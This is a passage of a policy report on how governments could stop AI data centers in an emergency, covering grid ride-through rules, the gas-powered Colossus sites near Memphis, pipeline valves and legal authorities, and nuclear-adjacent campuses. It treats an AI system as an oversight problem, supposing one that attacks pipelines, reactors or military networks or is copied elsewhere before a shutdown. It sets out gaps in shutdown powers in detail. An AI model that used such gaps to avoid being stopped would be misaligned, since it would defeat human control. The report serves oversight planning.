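NERC's first standards would apply to computational loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). NERC and PJM both submitted their proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). The first standards cover connection requirements and the data that planners need. A NERC draft white paper suggests using ERCOT's rule as the starting point for the later ride-through limits, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*.

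PJM already serves about 10 GW of these loads and expects to add up to 30 GW by 2030. In *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026), it says its proposed rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had been following them.

PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), from September, would require a data center to stay connected for at least a quarter of a second when voltage falls below half its normal level, and for longer during milder dips. The short circuits in July lasted at most a twentieth of a second. Once the voltage recovered, the data center would have two seconds to return to at least 90% of its earlier load.

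The draft also bans switching to generators just because a certain number of dips have occurred. If a site's equipment can't work without counting dips, it must tolerate at least six in 90 seconds. That would have covered the roughly six short circuits of July 22.

ERCOT's rule is similar but exempts sites that were operating or had approval to start up by November 14, 2025, and some with earlier connection agreements, according to Egan and Choi's *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (2026). The Abilene campus may be exempt. Many Texas data centers will therefore still be able to disconnect without warning, and the Texas grid is the less able of the two to withstand it.

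None of these rules should prevent an ordered disconnection. They govern how a data center's equipment reacts to a disturbance while the grid is still supplying it. They don't require the utility to keep supplying power, and they no longer apply once the utility opens its breakers. PJM's draft explicitly excuses data centers that disconnect as part of automatic load shedding, but it doesn't mention manual orders. Adding a sentence to confirm that manual orders take priority over the ride-through rules would avoid a dispute later.

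The rules could even make a staged cut safer. If neighboring data centers have to tolerate brief high voltage, disconnecting one campus is less likely to cause others to disconnect, and the operator can be more confident that a 1,000 MW step won't become larger.

In early 2027, PJM plans to develop rules that would limit how fast a data center may change its load. An operator ordered to switch off every server at once might have to break those rules. PJM should exempt government-ordered shutdowns, but still require someone to warn its control room first.

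## Gas turbines, batteries and gas supply at the Colossus campuses

In mid-2026, Colossus 2, the second-largest AI data center in Epoch AI's ranking, got its electricity from gas turbines that its owner ran and none from a utility, so cutting grid power would not stop it. To stop the computing there, officials would have to get the turbines switched off or cut off their gas. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, built Colossus 2 and the older Colossus 1 in and around Memphis, Tennessee, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026.

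### What powers the two sites

xAI turned to gas because utilities had told it that a large grid connection would take years. It brought in mobile generators in June 2024 and started up Colossus 1 that September, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by a company that tracks energy projects. Colossus 1 has since gained about 300 MW of grid power, and xAI has removed many of its turbines.

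Colossus 2's turbines stand on the site of a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. They burn gas there and supply electricity to the data center across the state line in Memphis, as Gaffney notes in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. Neither Memphis nor Tennessee therefore has direct authority over the plant.

The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) is the best public inventory of the plant. It is a July 30 settlement between the state and MZX Tech, the SpaceX subsidiary that operates the turbines. It lists 69 temporary turbines with a combined rating of 1,776 MW and sets a shutdown deadline for each. Eleven had to stop by August 28. The other 58 may still run in early December, with an expected output of about 1,430 MW in local conditions, though MZX may have switched some off early. Sixteen of these must stop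 by the end of the year, and the last 42, rated at 1,200 MW in total, have deadlines between March and July 2027.

| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | About 300 MW | None in mid-2026 |
| Gas turbines | 12, about 198 MW | Up to 58 temporary ones, about 1,430 MW |
| Large batteries | 119 Tesla Megapacks, about 120 MW | Unclear |
| Air permits | For 15 turbines | None for the temporary turbines, one for 41 permanent ones |

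The 41 permanent turbines should provide about 1,200 MW. MZX had installed none of them by mid-May, but Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* suggests that it has since started installing them. The permit covers eight such turbines of 50 MW each.

The battery figures are less certain. Cleanview counted 119 Megapacks in satellite images of Colossus 1, but its timeline and Electrek both report that 168 were deployed. xAI may have moved some elsewhere. A newsletter on SpaceX's share offering, *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*, mentions a "gigawatt-scale" Megapack installation that SpaceX paired with gas turbines in 2026. That installation may be serving Colossus 2.

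Solaris Energy Infrastructure has rented many turbines to xAI, so an order addressed only to the turbines' owner could go to the wrong company. Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at the two sites, so a shutdown aimed at Grok could also interrupt Anthropic's work.

### What would still run without the grid

If the Tennessee Valley Authority and Memphis's city utility cut the grid supply to both sites while Colossus 1 was drawing 300 MW in total, its turbines could supply about two thirds of that. Its 119 Megapack batteries, which store roughly 3.9 MWh each, could supply the other 100 MW for about four and a half hours if fully charged, and Colossus 1 might not slow down at all until then. If it was drawing about 500 MW, the most the grid and turbines could provide together, the turbines could supply only 40% of that.

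Cutting grid power would not interrupt Colossus 2, because the turbines can supply its full load. Epoch AI estimates that its computing hardware needs about 946 MW. The total is about 1,135 MW if cooling and other equipment add a fifth. Across the two sites, between 82% and 93% of the load could keep running indefinitely without the grid.

The turbines also have spare capacity. MZX could lose nine of its 30 MW units and still run every server, so an order that stopped only a few turbines would not shut down any servers. Harress (2026) reported in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that SpaceX planned to open two more data centers there in November and December, so the margin may soon shrink.

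These estimates depend on Colossus 2 still having no grid connection. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reached the same conclusion as Cleanview in June. But Memphis's utility had studied supplying the site with between 260 MW and 1,100 MW, and the Southaven site still has high-voltage lines to a nearby TVA plant. Anyone planning to stop the turbines should first make sure the grid can't replace them.

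Many powers over electricity also don't apply to a data center that is off the grid. A utility can't shed a load it doesn't serve, and a grid operator has no reason to register that load. Section 215A, the federal power to respond to attacks on the grid, applies to owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure, and a campus with no grid connection is arguably none of these. The 2026 federal orders to run backup generators covered machines on the customer's side of the meter, but those customers normally drew power from the grid.

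### Other data centers that make their own power

Few data centers ran this way in 2026, but developers were planning many more. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas counted 59 American projects that would generate their own power, about 90 GW in total. That was more than a quarter of the data center capacity planned in the country. Developers had announced 92% of the 90 GW since the start of 2025.

| Status in mid-2026 | Projects | Capacity |
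|---|---|---|
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 MW |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 MW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 MW |
| Announced only | 33 | 53,291 MW |

The two Colossus sites had three quarters of the operating capacity. The rest was the 360 MW plant at Abilene, which Crusoe completed in January, and a 132 MW plant in Sterling, Virginia. Thomas expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be operating by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. Companies may never build much of what they have announced, but even the low forecast for 2027 is well over twice the mid-2026 total.

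Thomas attributes the trend mainly to long waits for grid connections and says Texas's Senate Bill 6 may have encouraged it. If so, relying on grid cuts for an emergency stop could gradually make them less useful.

Many of these plants will also consist of hundreds of small engines instead of a few large turbines. Oracle ordered 620 engines totaling 2,300 MW for its Texas sites, and Meta's planned 366 MW plant in El Paso will have 813 engines. Someone inside the plant could probably stop them all from a control room. But without the owner's cooperation, stopping the engines one by one would take hours, and closing the valve on their gas line could be much faster.

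### How long each source lasts

A government that cut the grid supply could wait for the on-site power to run out. The table shows how long that might take for a 1 GW load if each source had to supply all of it alone.

| Source | Assumed store of energy | Time at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| UPS batteries | 83 MWh | 5 minutes |
| Large batteries | 1,000 MWh | 1 hour |
| Diesel generators | 1.9 million gallons | 27 hours |
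| Gas turbines | None on site | Until the gas stops |

The UPS figure assumes a typical design, and the figure for large batteries is the amount xAI planned for Memphis, according to Electrek. These batteries also smooth sharp swings in a training run's power demand, so they may not be full when officials cut the power.

The diesel figure assumes the same storage per megawatt as at a data center planned in Rankin County, Mississippi. Its developer, AVAIO Digital, has applied to install 50 engines of 3,000 kilowatts. At full load, each would empty its 5,600-gallon tank in about 27 hours, which works out at 0.069 gallons per kilowatt-hour (kWh), close to the usual planning figure of 0.07. At half load, the tanks would last about two days. At 0.07 gallons per kWh, a load of 1 GW burns 70,000 gallons an hour, or 1.68 million gallons a day.

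After that, the operator would need about 210 tanker trucks a day, or one every seven minutes. Police could stop them at the gate, so diesel is the easiest of the long-lasting sources to cut off if the government can wait a day. But a day is plenty of time to copy a model elsewhere. Full diesel backup for 1 GW would take more than 330 engines of that size, and a company might not buy them for training halls, since a training run can resume from its last checkpoint.

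The air permit would not prevent the engines from running. Harress reports that the draft permit sets no limit on running them during emergencies and doesn't clearly define "emergency." If the government cut off a data center's grid power, the operator could argue that the loss was an emergency, unless the order also required the engines to stay off.

Of the on-site power sources, gas turbines can keep a campus running the longest after grid power is cut. At 9,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kWh, 1 GW of turbines burns 216 billion Btu a day, or about 208 million cubic feet of gas. A million American homes use roughly that much on an average day.

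The rate of 9,000 Btu is a little low for this equipment. Manufacturers' figures for small turbines like those at Southaven mostly fall between 8,500 and 9,700 Btu, but they leave out the heat that escapes in the exhaust as water vapor. Gas suppliers include that heat when they measure what they sell, which adds about 11%. A realistic daily total is therefore 226,000 to 258,000 million Btu. Nobody stores that much gas beside a data center, so the turbines need a continuous pipeline supply.

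### From the pipeline to the turbine

SpaceX relies "significantly on natural gas and gas turbine technology" to power its data centers, according to its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share offering. The prospectus lists continued access to gas among the company's risks.

Gas usually travels from producing regions through an interstate transmission pipeline at high pressure. At a delivery station, often called a city gate, the pipeline company measures the gas and hands it to a local distributor, which lowers the pressure and pipes it to customers. A power plant may instead connect directly to the transmission pipeline. Each stage has valves, and the company that controls them usually differs from stage to stage.

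| Valve | Who can close it | What loses gas |
|---|---|---|
| Main valve on the transmission pipeline | Pipeline company, often remotely | Everyone downstream who has no other supply |
| Delivery station | Pipeline company | The distributor or power plant connected there |
| Customer's service valve | Local distributor, if there is one | The site |
| Fuel valves at the plant | Plant operator | The whole plant or a single turbine |

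Memphis Light, Gas and Water distributes both gas and electricity, so it can probably close the valve to Colossus 1's turbines and open the breakers that connect the site to the grid. This one city-owned utility could then cut off every power source except the batteries and any diesel generators.

The Southaven plant, by contrast, may well connect directly to a transmission pipeline, because it needs far more gas than an ordinary distribution main can carry and occupies the site of an older power plant. If so, only the pipeline company could shut off its gas from outside. According to Cleanview, the Memphis buildings of Colossus 2 have only a small gas line, so SpaceX couldn't easily generate the power there instead.

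The fastest valves are at the plant, where every gas turbine has a fuel valve that closes within about a second when the machine trips. Operators use these valves routinely. Another option on site is to open the breakers on the lines that carry electricity to the data centers. If those lines run at 34.5 kV and carry about 60 MW each, as at a typical campus, there must be at least 19 of them. Opening that many breakers in one switchyard is quick, but both methods need MZX's staff or someone willing to take over from them.

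A pipeline company could shut off the gas without help from anyone at the plant. The turbines would take longer to stop, because the pipe downstream of the closed valve would still hold gas. Five miles of pipe two feet across, at a pressure of 600 pounds per square inch, contain about 3.5 million cubic feet of gas. If the turbines could use half of that before the pressure fell too low, a 1 GW plant would run for another 12 minutes after the valve closed.

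Federal rules from 2022 require many new large pipelines to have valves that operators can shut within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture, which gives some idea of how fast the valve itself might close. On older pipelines, a crew may have to drive to a valve and close it by hand. As with a utility's breakers, a company would be much faster if it had already identified the right valve and tested the procedure.

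A gas cut gives the network's operator more time to adjust than a grid cut does. Pipeline pressure rises over minutes or hours after a large customer stops drawing gas, while grid frequency and voltage rise within seconds of losing a large load. If the data center is also off the electric grid, officials could stop the whole site at once without destabilizing either network.

### Who may order the gas cut off

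No federal agency has a general power to cut off a single gas customer. Existing federal powers over gas deal with shortages or dangerous pipes, much as those over electricity deal with shortages.

| Authority | What it controls | When it can restrict gas |
|---|---|---|
| FERC | Interstate pipelines' rates and service | Mainly a gas shortage |
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration | Pipeline safety | A pipeline is hazardous |
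| State utility commissions | Local distributors | A shortage, or unsafe or unpaid service |
| President, under the Natural Gas Policy Act | Allocation of gas in an emergency | A severe gas shortage |

FERC has more authority over gas customers than over electricity customers. In October it rejected PJM's curtailment plan partly because states decide which retail customers lose electricity. But in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed FERC's predecessor to regulate how an interstate pipeline rationed gas in a shortage, even among customers that bought the gas directly for their own use. If Southaven connects directly to an interstate pipeline, FERC could approve rules that put it among the last to receive gas in a shortage.

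Those rules would take effect only when gas was scarce. At other times, the Natural Gas Act mostly protects the customer, because an interstate pipeline generally can't abandon service without FERC's approval. A pipeline company that closed a valve at an official's informal request might break the law as well as its contract.

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, can act much faster. When an unsafe condition creates an imminent hazard, it can issue an emergency order restricting or stopping the use of a pipeline without notice or a hearing. But the hazard has to come from the pipeline. The agency could act if an AI system had broken into a pipeline's controls and was raising the pressure. Declaring a sound pipeline unsafe because of what the customer did with the gas would stretch the law.

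State commissions have about the same powers over gas as over electricity. But they don't regulate interstate pipelines, and a city-owned distributor like Memphis's is often exempt from state regulation. Under state emergency law, a governor could order MZX to stop its turbines. If the governor instead ordered an interstate pipeline company to close a valve, the company could reply that its service is a federal matter.

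The Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978, which Congress passed after severe winter shortages, lets the president allocate gas to high-priority uses, such as heating homes and running hospitals, for up to 120 days. Data center turbines would be an obvious source of that gas, since 1 GW of turbines burns as much gas as a million homes. But the president must first find that a severe shortage exists or is imminent and that it endangers supplies for high-priority uses. The president couldn't make that finding on a mild day with full pipelines.

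Another law from 1978, the Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act, comes closer to what an emergency stop needs, because it lets the president forbid power plants from burning gas at all. But the president can use this power only during a severe national interruption in energy supplies, and the law's definition of a power plant mainly covers plants that sell their electricity, whereas MZX's turbines supply its own parent company.

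The Defense Production Act might also be the best federal option for cutting off gas, but when gas is plentiful, such an order would face the same doubts about scarcity as an order to cut off electricity.

### Pipelines that stay within Texas

Texas has a very large network of pipelines that never cross the state's border, and FERC has little authority over them. The Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil and gas regulator, oversees their rates and service and enforces most of the safety rules. A data center in Texas could get its gas from a Texas well through one of these pipelines, and the state would have authority over the whole route.

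This makes Texas the easiest state in which to cut off gas and grid power together. State bodies regulate the electricity, the gas and the air permits, and the governor's disaster powers cover all three. If the 360 MW plant at Abilene burns gas from such a pipeline, the governor could try to cut off that gas and disconnect the campus from the grid in the same order.

The Railroad Commission has also shown that it can change within a day who gets gas. On February 12, 2021, as a winter storm approached and three days before widespread blackouts began, it issued an emergency order that put homes, hospitals and similar customers first and the power plants serving them second. It has since written permanent rules on priorities. A plant serving only a data center might rank below one serving the public, though the company could argue that both are power plants.

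The 2021 order dealt with a real shortage, and the commission has never had to decide whether it may cut off a customer when gas is plentiful. The president's emergency powers under the Natural Gas Policy Act extend to pipelines within a state, so Texas would not have sole control in a national gas shortage.

### Other gas customers and stored fuel

If officials shut the valve on a gas line that serves only the plant, they harm only the data center's users. Shutting a valve on the main pipeline could also cut off towns, factories and other power plants. At Southaven, those might include the nearby TVA plant, and losing it on a cold evening could cause the electricity shortage that officials had hoped to avoid.

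Gas is also much slower to restore than electricity. When pressure in a distribution system drops too far, pilot lights go out and air can enter the pipes. Workers then have to close the valve at every home and clear the pipes before turning the gas back on, and return to each home to relight the appliances. In January 2019, low pressure left about 7,500 customers around Newport, Rhode Island, without gas in freezing weather, and it took about a week to restore service to all of them. An emergency stop should therefore use a valve upstream of a city gate only if there is no alternative.

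Stored fuel could keep some turbines running after the pipeline closes. General Electric's TM2500 and Mitsubishi's FT8, which make up most of the Southaven fleet, come in versions that also burn liquid fuel. The state's inventory lists all 69 turbines as gas-fired, but an inspector would have to check for liquid-fuel equipment and tanks. Turbines generating 1 GW would burn about 66,000 gallons of diesel an hour, so a million-gallon tank would last about 15 hours.

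Trucks could also deliver liquefied natural gas. A large tanker holds about 830 million Btu, so replacing the pipeline for 1 GW would take about 260 deliveries a day, plus equipment to turn the liquid back into gas. Supplying the whole site this way isn't realistic at short notice, but five deliveries a day could keep about 20 MW running, enough for several thousand advanced chips. An order to stop a campus should therefore cover fuel deliveries as well as the pipeline.

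### How fast regulators acted on the turbines

The dispute over air pollution at Southaven is the best evidence of how long it can take to stop a data center's own power plant. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that turbines on trailers didn't need air permits if each stayed for less than a year, because they counted as "mobile sources". The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued. It argued that machines weighing 200,000 pounds and more than 100 feet long aren't mobile, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

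The table lists the steps in the dispute and the number of turbines on site at each one, based on the arrival and retirement dates in the state's inventory. Most of the court dates come from The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step | Temporary turbines |
|---|---|---|
| February 13 | The NAACP gives notice that it will sue | 27 |
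| April 14 | The NAACP sues | 37 |
| May 6 | The NAACP asks for an immediate order to stop the turbines | 54 |
| June 15 | The federal government asks the court to dismiss the case | 60 |
| July 30 | The state and MZX agree on retirement dates | 69 |
| October 19 | The judge refuses the government's request | Up to 58 |
| October 30 | The judge rejects xAI's own request to dismiss the case | Up to 58 |

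The number of turbines more than doubled while the case went on. Between late March and mid-July, MZX added 42 turbines rated at 1,200 MW in total, as much as the whole grid connection at Abilene. The number later fell because of the state's one-year limit, not a court order.

The October 30 ruling was a serious defeat for xAI. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the judge held that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the state's opinion did not bind the court. But the ruling only allowed the case to continue, and it came more than eight months after the NAACP's notice. In early May, the NAACP had asked the judge to stop the turbines in the meantime, but the judge doesn't seem to have decided on that request by October 30.

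Fines would not have stopped the turbines either. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of 58 turbines as a separate violation, the fines would total about $7.2 million a day. Anthropic pays about $41 million a day for computing at the two sites.

Mississippi's regulators didn't want to stop this power plant, so the case doesn't show that regulators need eight months to stop one. They approved the permit for the 41 permanent turbines in March, and the permit board upheld it after a hearing in November, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026). In the July order, the state agreed that MZX had broken none of its permit rules. Environmental groups complained that the order would let the pollution continue for another year, Memphis Flyer reported.

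The federal government also sided with the company. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice wrote that the NAACP threatened national security by trying to "shut off the power supply" for AI that supports military operations. According to Gaffney, a Pentagon official told the court that Grok was one of only four leading American commercial models suitable for national security work. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that after losing on October 19, the department filed its own claim against the NAACP, again seeking the power to end the case.

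So the case mostly shows what outsiders can achieve against a data center that both governments want to keep open. A government that had decided on an emergency stop would move faster, but it would face some of the same arguments. SpaceX could cite the Justice Department's own national security warnings against the shutdown, and the Pentagon might object to losing a model it uses.

The case also produced information that would help in an emergency. The state now has a list of every temporary turbine by type, size and date, and MZX must report every two weeks which ones it has switched off. In opposing the NAACP's request, xAI said its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines, according to Cleanview. If that is true, stopping the turbines would stop the computing once the batteries ran down.

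Regulators elsewhere have had more success with unbuilt plants. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply a 2,450 MW plant for OpenAI and Oracle, and Thomas expects the project to miss its 2027 opening as a result. In New Jersey, the lack of an air permit has delayed a 400 MW plant for a data center that will serve Microsoft. Permits are a strong control before construction because the company needs the regulator's approval. Once the turbines are running, a regulator or court has to act against the company, which benefits from any delay.

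### Emergency orders under the Clean Air Act

Section 303 of the Clean Air Act allows much faster action than an ordinary permit case. It applies when pollution presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can ask a federal court to stop the pollution immediately. If a lawsuit would be too slow, the EPA can issue an order itself after consulting state and local authorities. The order takes effect at once and lasts up to 60 days, or longer if the EPA files suit within that time.

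The EPA has used this power rarely but quickly. During severe smog in Birmingham, Alabama, in November 1971, it obtained an overnight court order that made 23 companies cut production. In May 2021, two days after the latest in a series of accidents at the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands, it ordered the refinery to stop operating for at least 60 days. The refinery had already paused operations, so the case doesn't show how quickly the agency can stop a company that resists.

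Section 303 fits on-site generation better than most federal powers do. It expressly covers moving sources of pollution as well as fixed ones, so the argument over trailers wouldn't matter. It would also apply to diesel generators, so one order could forbid a campus to burn any fuel. If a utility cut the grid supply at the same time, the campus would have only its batteries.

The difficulty is that the danger must come from the pollution. The EPA could make a serious case at Southaven. The first 27 turbines alone could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, a page by lawyers for the NAACP. But the turbines had been running for more than a year by late 2026, so the agency would have to explain why the danger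 had become urgent just when officials began to worry about an AI model.

A judge could easily see the explanation as a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a census question because the government's stated reason for it appeared contrived. An honest order would have to rest on the pollution alone and end when the company installed better filters or switched to cleaner turbines. MZX's 14 best-equipped temporary turbines can already meet the permanent permit's limits, according to the state's July order. They could supply about 180 MW, enough for roughly a sixth of Colossus 2.

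## The Susquehanna nuclear plant and regulators' power to stop a reactor

Gas turbines stop within minutes once someone closes their pipeline, but a nuclear reactor holds up to two years of fuel, so a data center wired directly to a reactor might seem able to run for a long time without the grid. Amazon has a campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in northeastern Pennsylvania. Talen Energy owns most of the plant, whose two reactors can produce about 2,500 MW.

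### From a direct connection to the grid

Talen developed the data center campus, planned for up to 960 MW, and sold it to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, in 2024. The deal included a long-term supply of electricity directly from the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. This made the data center a co-located load, a customer connected on the power plant's side of its grid connection. The existing agreements allowed the plant to supply up to 300 MW this way, and PJM asked FERC to raise the limit to 480 MW.

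On November 1, 2024, FERC voted two to one against expanding the plant's direct supply to the data center. The decision did not disconnect any existing supply. Commissioner Mark Christie, in the majority, wrote that PJM had not proved its case and that approval would set a precedent for similar projects. The utilities AEP and Exelon had complained that the data center would benefit from the grid without paying for it, which could cost them as much as $140 million a year. The plant's owner disputed that figure, according to Energy Central's *FERC dumps PJM data center-nuclear plant co-location plan* (2024).

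In June 2025, Talen and Amazon announced a new arrangement, a contract for up to 1,920 MW for this campus and others across Pennsylvania. POWER Magazine reported that the plant would send its output to the grid, Talen would be the retail supplier, and the local utility, PPL Electric Utilities, would deliver the power. Talen said the new setup did not need FERC's approval, according to Utility Dive.

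The companies planned to make the switch in spring 2026, after transmission upgrades and during a refueling outage. *TLN Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) discusses an outage at one of the reactors, and *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026) shows that Talen was still counting on income from the Amazon contract in November. Neither fact proves that the new wiring is in service, so officials planning an emergency stop should check with PPL.

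Who can cut a data center's power depends on how it is wired. Under the direct connection, PPL's breakers were between the plant and the grid. Opening them would have separated 2,500 MW of generation from every other customer while leaving the data center connected to the plant. Only Talen or Amazon could have disconnected the data center alone, and the expansion to 480 MW would have increased the amount of computing that PPL could not disconnect.

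When the campus gets its power through the grid, PPL can disconnect it while the reactors keep running, much as AEP can at Abilene. An order to disconnect should go to PPL, not to Talen, which only sells the power. The companies switched to grid supply for business reasons, but the switch also makes an emergency stop easier.

### New rules for data centers beside power plants

Other companies still want direct connections, so FERC has been writing rules for them. FERC found PJM's terms for co-located loads unclear and inconsistent in its *Order on Show Cause Proceeding*, issued on December 18, 2025. It told PJM to create new kinds of transmission service for customers willing to limit how much they take from the grid. FERC issued a second order on June 18, 2026, summarized in National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026).

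| Service | What the data center may draw from the grid | When PJM curtails it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network service | Its full load | With other firm customers |
| Interim network service | Up to its full load, if the grid can spare it, until upgrades are finished | Before firm customers |
| Firm contract demand | Up to a fixed number of megawatts | With other firm customers |
| Non-firm contract demand | Up to an agreed amount, which can be zero | Before firm customers |

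Suppose a 500 MW data center takes 400 MW from a neighboring power plant and buys 100 MW of firm contract demand from the grid. If the plant shuts down, the data center must cut its use to 100 MW or supply the rest with its own generators. Stopping the plant could therefore remove most of the site's outside supply.

FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) requires everyone using the three new services to have controls or protective equipment that keeps their draw within the limit. PJM had proposed letting some customers go without limiting equipment and face penalties if they drew too much power. FERC replied that PJM itself doubted that financial penalties were enough.

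A group of developers described a simple version to FERC. It measures the flow of electricity at the site, adjusts the site's consumption or generation, and disconnects the site from the grid if necessary. PJM and the transmission line owners may review the equipment before agreeing to its use. Some sites will use a special protection scheme, which automatically takes a preset action, such as opening a breaker, when it detects a particular problem. FERC requires these schemes to be fully redundant, so that one still works if another fails or is out for maintenance.

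### Whether this equipment could stop a data center

Some of these rules would be very useful in an emergency stop. A redundant protection scheme makes the disconnection more reliable, although redundant feeds make a data center harder to switch off. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Establish New Rules and Guidelines for Co-Located Load*, the rules also call for separate metering of the data center and the power plant, and for live data that lets PJM monitor the site's use of the grid. Officials could then check, without asking the owner, whether the data center had stopped drawing from the grid.

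But the equipment limits only the power drawn from the grid, and a co-located data center also gets power from the plant. If the scheme opens the site's grid connection, the plant may keep feeding the servers. A data center that reserves zero megawatts of grid power stays within its limit even at full load, because the plant supplies its power. An emergency stop needs a breaker between the data center and everything that supplies it, including the plant.

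FERC left the number and location of the devices to the engineering judgment of PJM and the transmission owners, and refused to say that equipment might have to go on both sides of the connection. It also declined to decide who should own the equipment. Some sites may therefore end up without a breaker in the right place. PJM could ask for one that isolates only the data center and that the utility can operate remotely. The cost should be small, since the transmission owners told FERC that protective equipment costs very little compared with the rest of such a project.

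The legal grounds for using the equipment are also too narrow to cover a dangerous AI model when the grid is working normally. PJM can curtail the non-firm services before it calls on its emergency demand-response program, or when the transmission network can't carry enough power. A customer that ignores instructions twice loses the new service, but it can return to ordinary network service once any necessary upgrades are complete.

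The services may not start until June 1, 2029, the date PJM proposed, though FERC urged it to consider an earlier one. FERC has also not decided who has authority over retail customers served this way.

The June order also lets a power plant leave PJM's grid altogether and supply a data center in isolation. A gas plant could do this, and PJM would then have no connection left to cut. This is much less realistic for a nuclear plant, which needs outside electricity to stay safe.

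### What the 50 MW threshold changes

The 50 MW threshold in the June order is a billing rule and does not limit the size of on-site power plants. A utility pays for PJM's transmission network partly according to its customers' peak demand. It could previously subtract any amount of load served by behind-the-meter generation, but FERC accepted a limit of 50 MW at each location.

For example, a 300 MW data center with 300 MW of its own generation might once have counted as no load. Under the new rule, it would count as 250 MW, though its generators could still run and its servers could still use all 300 MW. Projects that had a contract by December 18, 2025, can keep the old treatment while the contract lasts, and on-site backup power doesn't count toward the threshold.

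This threshold is separate from the one that defines a large load in PJM's registry, although both are 50 MW. It does not create a switch or a duty to disconnect. It will help with an emergency stop mainly by giving owners of big on-site plants less reason to keep their load out of PJM's accounts.

Some factories use both electricity and steam from an on-site plant, and they stop when the plant does. FERC exempts such a plant from the 50 MW limit if the owner can show that "the load follows" when the generator goes offline. If regulators required the same of data centers, shutting down the power plant would shut down the computing. Most data centers, however, have backup power to keep them running when their main supply fails.

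### What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors. It can change, suspend or revoke a license, and its orders can take effect immediately if public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or if the owner willfully broke the rules. The owner can ask for a hearing and argue that the agency acted on mere suspicion, but the order normally stays in force in the meantime.

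The NRC has used this power quickly. In March 1979, after it learned of an error in the software used to check whether pipes could withstand an earthquake, it ordered five reactors to shut down within 48 hours. In March 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. In February 2002, after the September 11 attacks, it issued security orders, effective immediately, to every operating nuclear power plant.

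All of these orders dealt with dangers at the plants. A model running next door could be dangerous to the public without making the reactor any less safe, and the NRC would struggle to justify a shutdown on that basis. The government could cite the words "public interest" in the NRC's rules, but those rules can't give the agency more authority than the Atomic Energy Act does, and the Act covers nuclear materials and the facilities that use them. In 1969 a federal appeals court held that the NRC's predecessor could not use its safety powers to deal with a plant's hot water warming a river, because the harm didn't come from radiation. Later environmental laws required the agency to consider such effects but did not give it authority over a customer's computers.

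The NRC would have a much better case for ordering a shutdown if an AI system were attacking the reactor. Federal rules require nuclear plants to protect their important digital systems from cyberattack, and plants keep the most critical ones isolated from outside networks. If the NRC had evidence that an attack was getting through, it could order the reactor to shut down. It could also act on an ordinary physical danger from the data center, such as a fire in diesel tanks close to safety equipment. Either shutdown would protect the reactor but might leave the AI system's computers running.

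Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act has a broader test. When Congress declares war or a national emergency, the NRC may suspend any license, even for a safe reactor, if it judges this "necessary to the common defense and security". If Congress declared an emergency over an AI system attacking military networks, the NRC could plausibly find that cutting off the system's electricity met the test. The reactor's owner could reply that "common defense and security" concerns nuclear materials and secrets, as the D.C. Circuit suggested in a 1968 case about a different part of the Act.

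The larger obstacle is that Congress must make the declaration. Presidents often declare national emergencies, but their declarations wouldn't activate section 108, and Congress has not declared war since 1942. If Congress could agree on a declaration within hours, it could also pass a law ordering the data center to shut down, which would be simpler and more likely to work.

Section 108 also lets the NRC order a plant to operate, with compensation for damage. That power could be more useful here, because the government would usually want the reactors to keep supplying everyone else while the utility disconnected the data center.

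### Why stopping the reactors may not stop the servers

Suppose the NRC did order a shutdown at Susquehanna, and the campus now gets its power through the grid.

1. **The reactors stop.** Operators can insert the control rods and end the chain reaction within seconds, or they can reduce power over several hours, which is easier on the equipment. If only one reactor stops, the other can still produce about four times the 300 MW that the campus was allowed under the direct connection.
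2. **The grid makes up the difference.** PJM calls on other power plants to replace up to 2,500 MW. PPL's lines keep delivering power to the campus. Talen might have to buy electricity elsewhere to honor its contract, but that is a financial problem.
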